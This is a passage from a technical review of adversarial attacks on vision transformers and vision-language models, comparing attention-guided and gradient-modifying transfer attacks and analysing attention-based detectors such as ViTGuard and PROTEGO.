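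More recent work has found larger effects of position, but using guides other than attention. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) tested patch positions exhaustively on ImageNet, running classifiers over 150 million times. It found "hot spots" where patches covering as little as 2% of the image caused confident errors. Placing patches with the help of a segmentation program, which outlines objects without access to the classifier, raised success rates by 8 to 13 points over random or fixed positions on five architectures. That is several times the gain from attention in Patch-Fool, although the patches are larger and the models differ. The result also provides a baseline for attention maps, since an attacker who can get a good outline of the object from elsewhere may not need the model's attention to find it.

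*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) compared random, central and Grad-CAM-guided placement of 32- and 64-pixel patches on German traffic signs. Grad-CAM gave the highest success rates at both sizes, on vision transformers and other models. Because Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class score, this result does not show that attention weights would help. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) found that attention-guided placement beat random placement with everything else held fixed. It attacked models that control a simulated robot from camera images and written instructions, on ten tasks, and left stronger placement rules for later work.

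No published study appears to compare rollout, a single-layer map and random choice on image classifiers. An experimenter could do this by attacking each of the 196 patches of 200 images separately, with 250 steps per patch. These roughly 10 million gradient steps should take less than a day on one modern graphics processor. The results would give the success rate of the best possible choice and the average over all positions, which is the expected rate for random choice. The experimenter could then compare any map with these two rates without running another attack.

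## Transfer experiments: does attention from one model help against another?

Patch-Fool gained one to three points by choosing patches by attention, but it used the attention weights of the model it was attacking. In a transfer attack, the attention map has to come from a surrogate model, and researchers have had opposite expectations about whether that can work. Models trained to recognise the same objects may attend to the same parts of an image, so the attacker should be able to use a surrogate's map to decide where to concentrate the perturbation. Or attention may mostly reflect the peculiarities of one model. An attack that relies on it would then overfit to the surrogate, and the attacker should reduce attention's influence, as most work on image classifiers has tried to do.

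### Dropping the gradient through attention

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, built an attack called Pay No Attention, which changes only how the surrogate's gradient is computed. An attention head with tokens $Z$, attention matrix $A$ and value projection $W^V$ outputs $Z' = A\,Z\,W^V$. The matrix $A$ itself depends on $Z$, so by the product rule a small change in the tokens changes the output by

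$$dZ' = A\,(dZ)\,W^V + (dA)\,Z\,W^V.$$

The first term is the change in the values, weighted by the current attention weights, and the second is the change in those weights. Pay No Attention treats the attention weights as constants on the backward pass by setting $dA = 0$. Despite the method's name, attention still affects the gradient, because $A$ remains in the first term and tokens that receive more attention still receive more gradient.

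Suppose the loss rises with an output $z = w v_1 + (1-w) v_2$, where $v_1 = 1$, $v_2 = -1$ and the weight $w$ is 0.5. Brightening some pixel raises $v_1$ at a rate of 0.2 and lowers the first token's attention score at a rate of 1. The softmax turns that into a change in $w$ of $-w(1-w) = -0.25$. The two terms are

$$0.5 \times 0.2 = +0.1, \qquad -0.25 \times (1-(-1)) = -0.5.$$

The full gradient is −0.4, so an ordinary attack darkens the pixel. Pay No Attention uses only the +0.1 and brightens it. If the target has learned similar values but different queries and keys, brightening the pixel works better on the target, even though it weakens the attack on the surrogate.

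To test the idea, Wei and colleagues divided the 12 layers of ViT-Base into three groups of four and tried all eight combinations of keeping and dropping the attention gradient in each group. They used 2,000 images, $\epsilon = 16/255$ and ten steps without momentum. The average success rate on other transformers was lowest, at 29.9%, when the attack kept every attention gradient and highest, at 42.5%, when it dropped them all. (Their later ablation gives 27.0% for what seems to be the same baseline, so the gain is somewhere between 13 and 16 points.)

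This is surprisingly large, since Lovisotto and colleagues found that in most layers the gradient through the attention weights is tiny compared with the gradient through the values. But even a small term can flip the sign of a pixel's gradient where the other contributions nearly cancel.

The complete attack has two more parts. At each step, PatchOut uses only 130 of the 196 patches, chosen at random. A norm term in the loss rewards perturbations with a large total size, within the same limit on each pixel. The table gives average success rates with ViT-Base as the surrogate.

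| Components | Transformers | Convolutional networks | Adversarially trained convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 10.6% | 5.5% |
| PatchOut | 34.9% | 12.6% | 7.1% |
| Norm term | 37.8% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
| Pay No Attention | 42.5% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| PatchOut and norm term | 48.8% | 24.6% | 14.7% |
| Norm term and Pay No Attention | 49.7% | 22.4% | 13.5% |
| All three | 59.2% | 36.2% | 23.9% |

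Pay No Attention helps most by itself, and it still adds 10 points on transformers and 12 on ordinary convolutional networks when combined with the other two. PatchOut adds 9 points on transformers when added last. It chooses patches at random, so attacking a changing subset of the image evidently helps transfer regardless of which patches are chosen. An attack that selects patches by attention therefore has to beat random selection as well as an attack on the whole image.

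It is less clear why dropping the gradient works. Wei and colleagues suggest that it keeps patches from interacting, since earlier work on convolutional networks had linked weaker interactions within a perturbation to better transfer. But when they tested an attack that reduces those interactions directly, it succeeded only slightly more often than the plain iterative method (27.1% of images against 26.2%, averaged over eight transformer targets). Either the link is weak in transformers or that attack fails to reduce the interactions that matter.

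One result in the same study seems to count against the idea that transformers rely on the same regions. The Attention-Guided Transfer Attack, designed for convolutional networks, disrupts the regions that Grad-CAM highlights. It fooled the transformers on only 1% to 4% of images. Wei and colleagues conclude that the regions transformers rely on differ greatly between models, but one failure is weak evidence for that. An attack that merely aimed at the wrong regions should still do about as well as an unguided one, which succeeded on 20% to 35% of images. A rate near zero suggests that the method did not work on these surrogates at all. Comparing the models' maps on the same images would have been a more direct test.

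### Damping large gradients

In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023) argue that the most extreme gradients inside a surrogate model tend to belong to features that other models lack. On the backward pass, their attack zeroes the largest and smallest token gradients in each channel of the queries, keys, values and feed-forward network. For the attention matrix, it zeroes the gradients in the whole row and column of each extreme entry. It also scales down the remaining gradients.

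Setting a gradient to zero discards whatever useful information it held. In 2024, Ming, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, proposed a milder rule, Adaptive Token Tuning, which multiplies the largest token gradient in layer $\ell$ by

$$\gamma + \lambda\left(1 - \sqrt{\Phi_\ell / \Phi_{\ell+1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi_\ell$ is the variance of the token gradients in that layer, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.01$. If the variance is four times that of the next layer up, the factor is $0.5 + 0.01 \times (1-2) = 0.49$. So the attack roughly halves the largest gradients, with a slight adjustment to even out the layers. The attack also sets the attention gradient to zero in the deepest layers, on the argument that attention there is most specific to the model, and weakens it elsewhere.

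Ming and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 images with four surrogates. Every attack used $\epsilon = 16/255$, ten steps and momentum. PiT, CaiT and Visformer are variants of the vision transformer. The table gives average success rates on the other transformers, without any form of PatchOut.

| Surrogate | Momentum only | Pay No Attention | Token Gradient Regularization | Adaptive Token Tuning |
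|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 49.9% | 62.8% | 69.8% | 77.4% |
| PiT-Base | 36.7% | 63.9% | 78.7% | 85.9% |
| CaiT-Small | 70.1% | 79.2% | 84.8% | 91.2% |
| Visformer-Small | 42.5% | 54.9% | 62.7% | 67.0% |

Here a separate team finds that Pay No Attention adds 9 to 27 points to an attack that already uses momentum, so its benefit does not depend on a weak baseline. Yet Token Gradient Regularization, which treats attention as one component among several, does better with every surrogate. Part of Pay No Attention's gain may therefore come from removing some large, unstable gradients, which may also occur outside attention. Adaptive Token Tuning beats Token Gradient Regularization by 4 to 8 points on transformers and by an average of 10.5 points on seven convolutional networks, three of them adversarially trained.

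The ablations should show how much of this is due to attention, but they are hard to use because at least one set of results is probably mislabelled. One ablation removes the changes to the attention, query-key-value and feed-forward modules in turn. The other removes the rescaling, the weakening of gradients and the cut in deep layers. These are different experiments, yet their results agree to the decimal in all but one cell. A smaller, clearer test used rescaling as the only change. A fixed factor gave success rates of 67.0% to 87.2% on transformers, depending on the surrogate, and the adaptive factor added 0.7 to 3.0 points.

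Ming and colleagues also varied the number of deep layers in which the attack cuts the attention gradient completely. This changed the average success rate by less than two percentage points on every surrogate, and on Visformer the attack did best with no layers cut. The attack already weakens attention gradients in the layers it does not cut, so the result suggests that cutting them completely adds little once the large ones have been damped. The experiment does not test leaving the gradients intact.

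Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, alter attention on the forward pass instead. They first dropped random attention blocks from the surrogate while computing the perturbation, and found that dropping a few improved transfer but dropping many harmed it. Their method multiplies each attention weight in selected layers by a random number between $1-d$ and $1+d$, then applies the softmax again. For ViT-Base, $d$ is 25 and the method alters five of the twelve layers.

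They explain that such large factors push the new weights towards 0 or 1, where the softmax has almost no gradient, which would connect the method to Pay No Attention. But most weights are too small for this to happen. With 197 tokens, the average weight is 0.005, and multiplying it by a factor between −24 and 26 gives a number between about −0.12 and 0.13. The softmax of numbers that close together is nearly uniform. A weight can dominate its row afterwards only if it was already large and its random factor is positive. Gradients through a nearly uniform row of 197 weights are also small, so the connection to Pay No Attention still holds. In those five layers, the attack has largely replaced the surrogate's attention pattern with an even one.

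Combined with a second component that averages each layer's outputs over successive steps, this beat the best method that changes only the backward pass, by up to 7.0% on average across 13 targets. An attack can evidently transfer well without exact attention maps from nearly half of the surrogate's layers.

### Integrated gradients

Ma, Li and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, argued in 2023 for the opposite approach, of seeking out the regions that models share. Their guide is an attribution method that uses no attention weights. Integrated gradients compares an image $x$ with a baseline $b$, usually a black image, and gives pixel value $i$ the score

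$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(b + \xi(x-b))}{\partial x_i}\,d\xi.$$

The integral averages the gradient of $f$ over versions of the image that brighten gradually from black to the original. In practice the attack uses 20 versions. In the examples Ma and colleagues show, the resulting maps look alike for transformers and convolutional networks, with high scores on the object and low scores on the background. Their attack, Momentum Integrated Gradients, replaces the gradient in the momentum method with these scores.

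They attribute its success to implementation invariance, which means that two models that give the same output for every input have the same integrated gradients, whatever their internal design. Attention weights lack this property. For example, if a head's output projection is all zeros, its attention pattern can be anything without affecting the model's output. This is a good reason to doubt that attention carries over between models. But the ordinary gradient of the output with respect to the image is also implementation invariant, so this property can't explain why integrated gradients work better than plain ones.

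The attack is nonetheless strong. Ma and colleagues used 5,000 images, $\epsilon = 16/255$ and 25 steps. With DeiT-Base as the surrogate, the average success rate on five transformers rose from 68.0% with momentum alone to 89.9%, and on three convolutional networks from 51.1% to 81.2%. With Inception-v4, a convolutional network, as the surrogate, the rate on transformers rose from 26.9% to 63.0%. The ablation used ViT-Large as the target and DeiT-Small as the surrogate:

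| Attack | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 40.2% | 19.9% |
| Several steps | 52.5% | 62.2% |
| Several steps with momentum | 61.5% | 86.3% |

These figures do not show that attacking shared regions helps, because the attack takes the sign of the scores. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the baseline is black, the factor $x_i - b_i$ is never negative and hardly changes between steps. It then has almost no effect on a single-model attack, just as a fixed positive map would, and the attack mostly follows the sign of a gradient averaged over 20 dimmed copies of the image.

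A simpler explanation is that averaging over many versions of an image removes quirks of the surrogate's gradient. Other transfer attacks do this without any attribution, including one that averages over dimmed copies. Ma and colleagues found that adding integrated gradients to three such attacks, including the one with dimmed copies, raised success rates by about 5 to 23 points, so the choice of copies seems to matter. Their attack also computes 500 gradients per image, 20 times as many as a momentum attack with the same number of steps. A fair baseline would use the same amount of computation on random variations of the image.

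### Attention as a guide in vision-language models

In 2026, two studies used attention to decide which image regions to perturb. Both concern vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them.

*Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack meant to make a model describe an image as something it does not show. The attack is abbreviated SAGA but is unrelated to the SAGA of 2021. Its attention map comes from one open model and shows how much the words of that model's own description attend to each patch, averaged over the heads of a single layer. The gradients come from other models, and the targets are ten further models, five of them closed, so the experiment does test whether one model's attention helps against another.

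The attack begins with the regions that receive the most attention and gradually moves outwards. Kwak and colleagues derive this order from the softmax. If three regions hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the attention and a perturbation cuts the first to 0.2, the other two share the remaining 0.8 in their old proportion. They now hold 0.48 and 0.32, so the second region becomes the most important.

The researchers first checked whether attention marks sensitive regions by taking one gradient step inside each of 1,000 regions and measuring how much the loss changed. In most layers of the three models they examined, the loss tended to change more for regions with more attention. The 1,000 regions came from only ten images, each paired with five target texts, so they are far from independent. For the attack, the researchers used the layer with the highest correlation between attention and change in loss.

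An ablation kept the schedule and varied only the choice of regions. On one closed model, the attack succeeded on 51.8% of images with high-attention regions, 47.2% with random regions and 46.2% with low-attention regions. On one open model, the rates were 64.8%, 62.9% and 60.5%. With 1,000 images, the advantage of high-attention regions over random ones is about two standard errors on the closed model and less than one on the open model. This advantage is similar in size to the one Fu and colleagues found with Patch-Fool, although the models and the task are quite different.

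The strongest earlier attack, which updates random crops from anywhere in the image, succeeded on 36% of images on the same closed model. So the new schedule with random regions accounts for about 11 of the 16 points gained, and attention for the other 5. Kwak and colleagues credit the order of the regions, because staying on a single high-attention region lowered the average success rate on four models from 49% to 35%. But that version also leaves most of the image unchanged. Visiting the same regions in reverse or shuffled order would show whether the order matters or only the area covered.

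They also tried maps from three different models. The map whose scores best predicted sensitivity gave the best attack, which supports using attention as a guide. But the average of the three maps did no better than the weakest one. If each map were a noisy estimate of regions that all models share, averaging should have reduced the noise.

*PA-Attack*, by Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses attention as a weight instead of a filter. Many vision-language models share the same vision encoder, and the attack uses that encoder's gradients to push its output tokens away from their original values. The attacker therefore knows part of the target, but the damage still has to transfer to the language model and the task. The loss weights each patch token's term by the class token's attention to it in a middle layer, which worked better than the last layer. The weights vary less than the attention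 itself, so a patch with attention of 0.05 counts only about two and a half times as much as one with 0.004. Because each pixel affects many tokens, weighting a token's loss can change the direction of the attack even with a single model, unlike putting a positive weight on a pixel's gradient.

Mei and colleagues measured how much of the target's score each attack removed on two captioning tasks and two question-answering tasks:

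| Attack | Steps | Captions, COCO | Captions, Flickr30k | Questions, TextVQA | Questions, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 72.8% | 48.4% |
| With attention weights | 100 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 50.9% |
| Plain | 150 | 94.8% | 93.7% | 77.9% | 48.8% |
| With attention weights and a guiding target | 150 | 96.2% | 95.5% | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| The same, weights recomputed after 50 steps | 150 | 96.5% | 95.7% | 86.3% | 56.4% |

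The attack steers towards an average of features from dissimilar images. Attention weights alone add 0.7 points on average, less than the 2.1 points from running the plain attack for another 50 steps. Recomputing the weights partway through adds 1.9 points, mostly on TextVQA. An attention map from the original image apparently becomes outdated as the perturbation grows, and attacks that compute the map only once lose some of its benefit.

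An attack can also try to disrupt attention itself. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, fooled ViT-Base on 86.4% of images by pushing the model's attention away from its original pattern. Pushing its final features away instead fooled it on 97.9%, and doing both fooled it on 98.4%. The attack had full access to the model, so these rates don't measure transfer, but like the PA-Attack results, they suggest that attention plays a small role once an attack already targets the features.

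### Comparing the two approaches

Pay No Attention and region sequencing appear to contradict each other, but they concern different parts of an attack. With $g_t$ for the surrogate's gradient and $M_t$ for a mask that is 1 on the patches the attack may update and 0 elsewhere, both fit the same step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(M_t \odot g_t)\right).$$

Dropping the attention gradient changes $g_t$, the direction in which each pixel moves, while using a map changes $M_t$, the set of pixels that move. Two models could attend to the same dog but differ in how their attention changes when a pixel on its ear gets brighter. In that case, the attacker should use the surrogate's map and drop its attention gradient.

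Ming and colleagues have already combined PatchOut with a guiding map, though they based the map on Grad-CAM instead of attention. Their version is more likely to keep patches with high scores. With ViT-Base as the surrogate, Adaptive Token Tuning fooled other transformers on 77.4% of images without PatchOut, 77.1% with random PatchOut and 80.3% with guided PatchOut. Across all surrogates and targets, guided selection beat random selection by 3.5 points. Some of this gain may come from the schedule, because the guided version starts with nearly all patches and discards more as the attack proceeds, while random PatchOut discards the same number every time.

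None of these attacks uses rollout or flow, and the transfer rates for the 2021 SAGA come from single-model attacks that do not use its map. Testing rollout would take only small changes to Pay No Attention with PatchOut. An experimenter could run the attack with and without the attention gradient. Each version would select 130 patches per step at random, with a preference for high rollout scores, or, as a control, with the same preference after shuffling the scores among the patches. Gains of two or three points are likely, so the test would need about 10,000 images. With 1,000 images and success rates near 50%, the standard error of a difference between two independent samples is 2.2 points.

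Another experimental condition could address the disagreement over shared regions by selecting patches with the target's own rollout map while taking gradients from the surrogate. A real attacker can't read the target's attention weights, but an experimenter can. If the target's map improves the attack and the surrogate's does not, the useful part of attention is specific to each model. If neither map beats random selection, the problem is using rollout to select patches, and a surrogate that attends to the same regions as the target would not help.

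## How the maps change under attack, and detectors that use this

Attention-guided attacks usually compute the map from the original image. The map can change as the perturbation grows, which may be why PA-Attack did better when it recomputed its weights partway through. Several groups have compared maps before and after an attack, some to explain why attacks succeed and others to detect them.

### Corrupted patches and adversarial patches

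In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared two kinds of damage to image patches. A corrupted patch has an ordinary defect such as noise or blur, while an adversarial patch contains pixels optimised to cause an error. Differences in training can affect robustness as much as architecture does, so they trained DeiT models and ResNets with the same settings. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that two of the models misclassified after the patches were damaged.

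| Patches altered, out of 196 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 corrupted | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 196 corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1 adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

The transformer copes better with corrupted patches and much worse with adversarial ones, and rollout maps suggest why. On an unaltered photograph of a dog, the map is brightest on the dog's head. Corrupted patches get low rollout scores even when they cover part of the dog, and the rest of the dog stays bright. When the patch is adversarial, the bright region moves to the patch. Gu and colleagues conclude that attention lets the model ignore corrupted patches, but that an attacker can use the same mechanism to fool it.

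Their attack maximises only the classification loss, for up to 10,000 steps, yet the attention maps still shifted. A shift is expected with Patch-Fool, which optimises directly for attention to the patch. Here it suggests that attracting attention helps to cause errors, although it could also be a side effect.

The rollout evidence consists of example pictures. Gu and colleagues' measurements instead use the gradient of the class score. On average, 1.98% of the gradient's total size lay inside the adversarial patch for DeiT-Small, and 0.42% for ResNet-50. One patch covers 0.51% of the image, so the transformer's share was about four times what an even spread would give. Still, the pixel with the largest gradient lay inside the patch in only 8.3% of cases. The gradient also differs from attention, because a patch that already holds nearly all of a head's attention can have a small gradient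 through the softmax. Adding up the rollout scores inside the patch for the same images would have tested the claim directly.

An attacker cannot use the map after the attack to choose a position, because the patch has already been placed. Gu and colleagues tried every position and found that the success rate on DeiT was similar across the image, even for photographs with the object in the centre. A map of such a photograph before the attack should highlight the centre. The bright spot in the later map therefore shows where the attacker put the patch, but is little evidence of whether another position would have worked as well. This is consistent with the small gain from choosing patches by attention in Patch-Fool.

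Gu and colleagues also moved finished patches without optimising them again. A patch moved by 16 pixels, exactly one grid position, still fooled DeiT-Tiny about 29% of the time, compared with only 2.5% for a patch moved by one pixel. They say this is because an aligned patch can still attract attention. But alignment preserves the patch's whole content, including the value vector it passes on, so the test does not separate the effect of attention from the effect of content.

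### Smoothing the attention weights

If attention to the patch causes the errors, limiting that attention should prevent some of them. Gu and colleagues divided every attention score by a temperature $T > 1$ before the softmax. Suppose a patch's score is 5 points above the scores of the 196 other tokens, which are all equal. Its weight is

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+196} = 0.43 \quad \text{for } T=1, \qquad \frac{e^{2.5}}{e^{2.5}+196} = 0.06 \quad \text{for } T=2.$$

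Smoothing at various temperatures made the models more robust to adversarial patches and rarely reduced their ordinary accuracy. An attacker can respond by raising the score further. With $T=2$, a lead of 10 points restores the weight of 0.43, so smoothing makes the attack harder but still possible.

Results from other architectures are consistent with this. Swin, which restricts attention to small windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks, and smoothing hardly changed its robustness. A Mixer model, which cuts the image into patches but mixes them with fixed learned weights instead of attention, misclassified 31.4% of images with one adversarial patch, close to ResNet-50's rate and about half of DeiT-Small's.

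These experiments are better evidence than the pictures, because they change how the model mixes patches and then count errors. But they don't fully isolate the effect of the attention shift. Swin and Mixer differ from DeiT in other ways, and smoothing lowers the weight of any patch that has more than its share of attention, whether or not the attack caused the excess.

### Small changes to the whole image

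In the Patch-Fool paper, Fu and colleagues attacked DeiT-Small with 20 steps of projected gradient descent at $\epsilon = 0.003$ and plotted how much the centre patch attends to every other patch in each layer. The maps barely changed, even in the deeper layers, and they took this as a sign that global attention protects transformers against existing attacks. Their own attack, Patch-Fool, clearly changed the maps.

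The comparison is uneven, though, because a change of 0.003 is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, while Patch-Fool could replace every pixel in its patch. The picture also shows only one image and follows attention from the centre patch, whereas the prediction comes from the class token. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) found that whole-image attacks made attention and Grad-CAM maps spread to regions away from the main object. The two observations are compatible if the maps shift more as the perturbation budget grows.

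### A detector built on rollout

Tests of detectors provide more systematic evidence, because they cover thousands of images. A defender who receives an image doesn't have the original to compare it with, so Sun, Nwodo and colleagues (2024), in *ViTGuard*, construct a substitute:

1. Hide a random half of the patches and let a masked autoencoder fill them in from the other half. This is a separate network, trained only on clean images.
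2. Run the classifier on both the incoming image $x$ and the rebuilt image $x'$.
3. Compute the class token's rollout scores up to a chosen layer $\ell$ for each image, and measure the distance $\|r_\ell(x) - r_\ell(x')\|_2$.
4. Reject the image if the distance exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets so that only 1% or 5% of clean images fail.

Rebuilding replaces half of the perturbed patches with ordinary-looking ones. If the perturbation changed the attention pattern, the two maps should differ more than for a clean image. A second detector compares the class token's vectors instead of its rollout scores, and a joint version rejects an image if either detector rejects it.

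For each dataset, Sun and colleagues picked the layer that worked best against the fast gradient sign method on separate images, then used it for every attack. They used the last layer for the two CIFAR datasets and the second for Tiny-ImageNet. They tested nine attacks on two ViT-Base models. The whole-image attacks that limit the change to each pixel had budgets of 0.03 or 0.06, which is 10 to 20 times the budget in the Patch-Fool picture. The table shows how many attacks the joint detector caught on Tiny-ImageNet at the two false-alarm rates. The Carlini–Wagner attack balances the size of the perturbation against how firmly the model makes the error.

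| Attack | 16-pixel patches, 1% | 16-pixel patches, 5% | 32-pixel patches, 1% | 32-pixel patches, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 86.7% | 96.4% | 89.7% | 96.2% |
| Patch-Fool | 93.4% | 97.3% | 71.8% | 83.7% |
| Transfer from DeiT-Tiny | 83.6% | 98.0% | 44.0% | 80.6% |
| Transfer from ResNet-18 | 43.2% | 86.8% | 12.9% | 46.2% |

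Detection is nearly perfect for the standard white-box attack and poor for perturbations computed on a convolutional network. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, even a detector that catches every attack and has a false-alarm rate of only 1% raises about ten false alarms for each real attack.

Most studies of rollout-guided attacks don't isolate the map's contribution, but Sun and colleagues did so for detection. They used the same rebuilt images throughout and changed only what the detector compares. The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The output column shows the better of two settings.

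| Attack | Rollout | Class-token vector | Pixels | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.899 | 0.897 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.942 | 0.989 | 0.627 | 0.946 |
| Patch-Fool | 0.994 | 0.780 | 0.668 | 0.828 |
| Transfer from ResNet-18 | 0.909 | 0.963 | 0.876 | 0.736 |

These scores are for the model with 16-pixel patches on Tiny-ImageNet. The class token's vector did better against the three whole-image attacks, and rollout did better against Patch-Fool, but the order varies with the dataset and the model. With 32-pixel patches, rollout scored 0.90 against transfer from ResNet-18 and the class token's vector scored 0.75. On the two CIFAR datasets, with 16-pixel patches, rollout was slightly ahead on every whole-image attack except Carlini–Wagner.

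Rollout's high scores against patch attacks may overstate how well it detects them. Sun and colleagues tested two such attacks, Patch-Fool and Attention-Fool. Both include an attention term in the loss, so the detector looks for exactly the change these attacks are designed to produce. An attacker could leave the term out with little loss of effectiveness, since it added little to Patch-Fool's success. The patches of Gu and colleagues, which attracted the model's attention without such a term, would be a fairer test.

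Rollout also carries over poorly to other transformers. On DeiT, its AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 across four attacks, while using the class token's vector gave at least 0.99. On CaiT, rollout's AUC fell to between 0.69 and 0.79. CaiT adds its class token only in the last few layers, so the detector had to use the last layer in which patches attend to one another.

### An attacker who knows the detector

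Sun and colleagues also assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier, the autoencoder and both detectors. They extended the Carlini–Wagner loss with two terms that keep the rollout scores and class-token vectors of the attacked and rebuilt images close together in every layer. Without a detector, this attack fooled the classifier on 55.8% of CIFAR-100 images and 42.4% of Tiny-ImageNet images. With the joint detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate, 24.3% of CIFAR-100 images and 11.6% of Tiny-ImageNet images fooled the classifier and escaped detection. At a 5% false-alarm rate, these figures fell to 6.7% and 5.6%.

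Their conclusion that the attack failed to compromise the detector doesn't fit the CIFAR-100 result, where 44% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the detector at the stricter setting (24.3/55.8), compared with 3% to 7% for the ordinary attack. The Tiny-ImageNet result suggests that the informed attack was weak. The ordinary attack fools the classifier on almost every image there, and the detector misses 10% to 13% of those at a 1% false-alarm rate. The informed attack managed 11.6%, although an attacker who knows more should do better than the ordinary attack.

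One likely difficulty for an attacker is that the autoencoder hides different patches each time, so a gradient computed for one set may not work for the next. The MAGE attack handles random defences by averaging the gradient over several random alterations, and an attacker could similarly average it over several sets of hidden patches. Until someone tries this, the detection rates for informed attackers are best treated as optimistic.

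An attacker can falsify explanations themselves, as Zheng, Li and Liu warn in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, so an unchanged map does not prove that the image is clean.

### Detectors that read features or class-specific maps

*PROTEGO*, the detector by Wu and colleagues, uses rollout only for illustration. The detector passes the class token's features from the transformer to a single linear layer trained on clean and attacked images. Wu and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with three models and six attacks: the fast gradient sign method, two iterative versions of it, the momentum method, Carlini–Wagner, and Patch-Fool with one patch. The AUC ranged from 0.925 to 1. The abstract reports every score as above 0.95, but two scores for the ViT-Base with 32-pixel patches are lower, at 0.925 for one of the iterative methods and 0.931 for Patch-Fool.

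Wu and colleagues report no detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate. A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly when few false alarms are allowed. The rollout and class-token detectors of Sun and colleagues had AUCs of 0.91 and 0.96 against attacks transferred from ResNet-18, yet together they caught only 43.2% of those attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Wu and colleagues also write that *PROTEGO* withstands informed attackers and unseen attacks, but they present no experiment with an informed attacker. Their method section describes subtracting the clean image's features from the attacked image's features. That can work during training, but a detector in use has no clean version to subtract.

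In their pictures of an eagle, rollout and gradient-weighted rollout both highlight the head and beak before the attack. Afterwards, the gradient-weighted map emphasises the edges of the image.

In *Unsupervised Adversarial Example Detection of Vision Transformers for Trustworthy Edge Computing*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) observed that Grad-CAM maps also differ between clean and attacked images. They called this difference "attention deviation" and built a detector to capture it. Su and Luo reduce a class-specific map to one number, the ratio of evidence for the predicted class to evidence against it, and use this ratio to flag attacks without retraining the model.

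Class-specific maps, unlike rollout, depend on the class chosen, and programs usually choose the class the model predicts. If an attack changes the prediction from "eagle" to "kite", the first map is computed for "eagle" and the second for "kite", so the maps could differ even if every attention matrix stayed the same. The change may still be useful for detection, but it is partly circular as evidence about how the attack works. Computing both maps for the same class would remove this effect.

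### Is concentrated attention more vulnerable?

In *PatchGuard*, Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) ask which attention patterns make a model easier to attack. Their models detect and locate anomalies, such as defects in manufactured objects or tumours in brain scans. They define attention degree as the average number of tokens that each token attends to, and argue that a low degree makes a model more vulnerable.

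The argument concerns a single attention layer without a residual connection. Let $S$ be the layer's attention weights and $R$ the change in its output that the attacker wants. Solving for the required change $\delta$ in the input tokens gives $\delta = U S^{+}$, where $S^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $S$ and $U$ depends on $R$, the value matrix and the change in attention. Nafez and colleagues then write

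$$\|\delta\| \le \lambda_{\max}\,\|U\|,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $S^{+}$. If every token attends only to itself, $\lambda_{\max}$ is 1. They expect it to be larger for other patterns, and infer that the attacker then needs a larger perturbation.

This inference doesn't follow, because the inequality gives an upper limit on the perturbation, and raising that limit doesn't force the attacker to use a larger perturbation. The eigenvalue is also a poor measure of how spread out attention is. When attention is perfectly even across $n$ tokens, every entry of $S$ is $1/n$ and the matrix is its own pseudo-inverse. This again gives $\lambda_{\max} = 1$, so by this measure the most even pattern is no safer than the most concentrated one.

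Spreading attention evenly should help against patch attacks, because with fixed attention weights, averaging over 197 tokens reduces a change in one token to 1/197 of its size. But whole-image attacks, the kind that Nafez and colleagues tested, can change all the tokens in the same direction, and then the average changes by as much as the tokens do.

They checked the idea on brain scans by sorting the images into five groups by attention degree in the last layer. Vulnerability, measured as the drop in localisation AUC under projected gradient descent, fell as attention degree rose in both an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained model also had a higher attention degree. The trend is only a correlation, and scans with concentrated attention may differ in other ways, such as tumour size or contrast.

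Their ablation is stronger evidence. During adversarial training, they added a loss term that raises small attention weights in the last layer to even out the pattern. The table gives detection AUCs, as percentages, on clean images and after 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent with $\epsilon = 8/255$.

| Dataset | Clean, without the term | Clean, with the term | Attacked, without the term | Attacked, with the term |
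|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 89.3 | 88.1 | 60.7 | 71.1 |
| VisA | 90.1 | 88.5 | 62.9 | 74.3 |
| BTAD | 88.6 | 85.3 | 74.3 | 82.1 |
| Brain scans | 95.2 | 94.3 | 72.0 | 81.0 |

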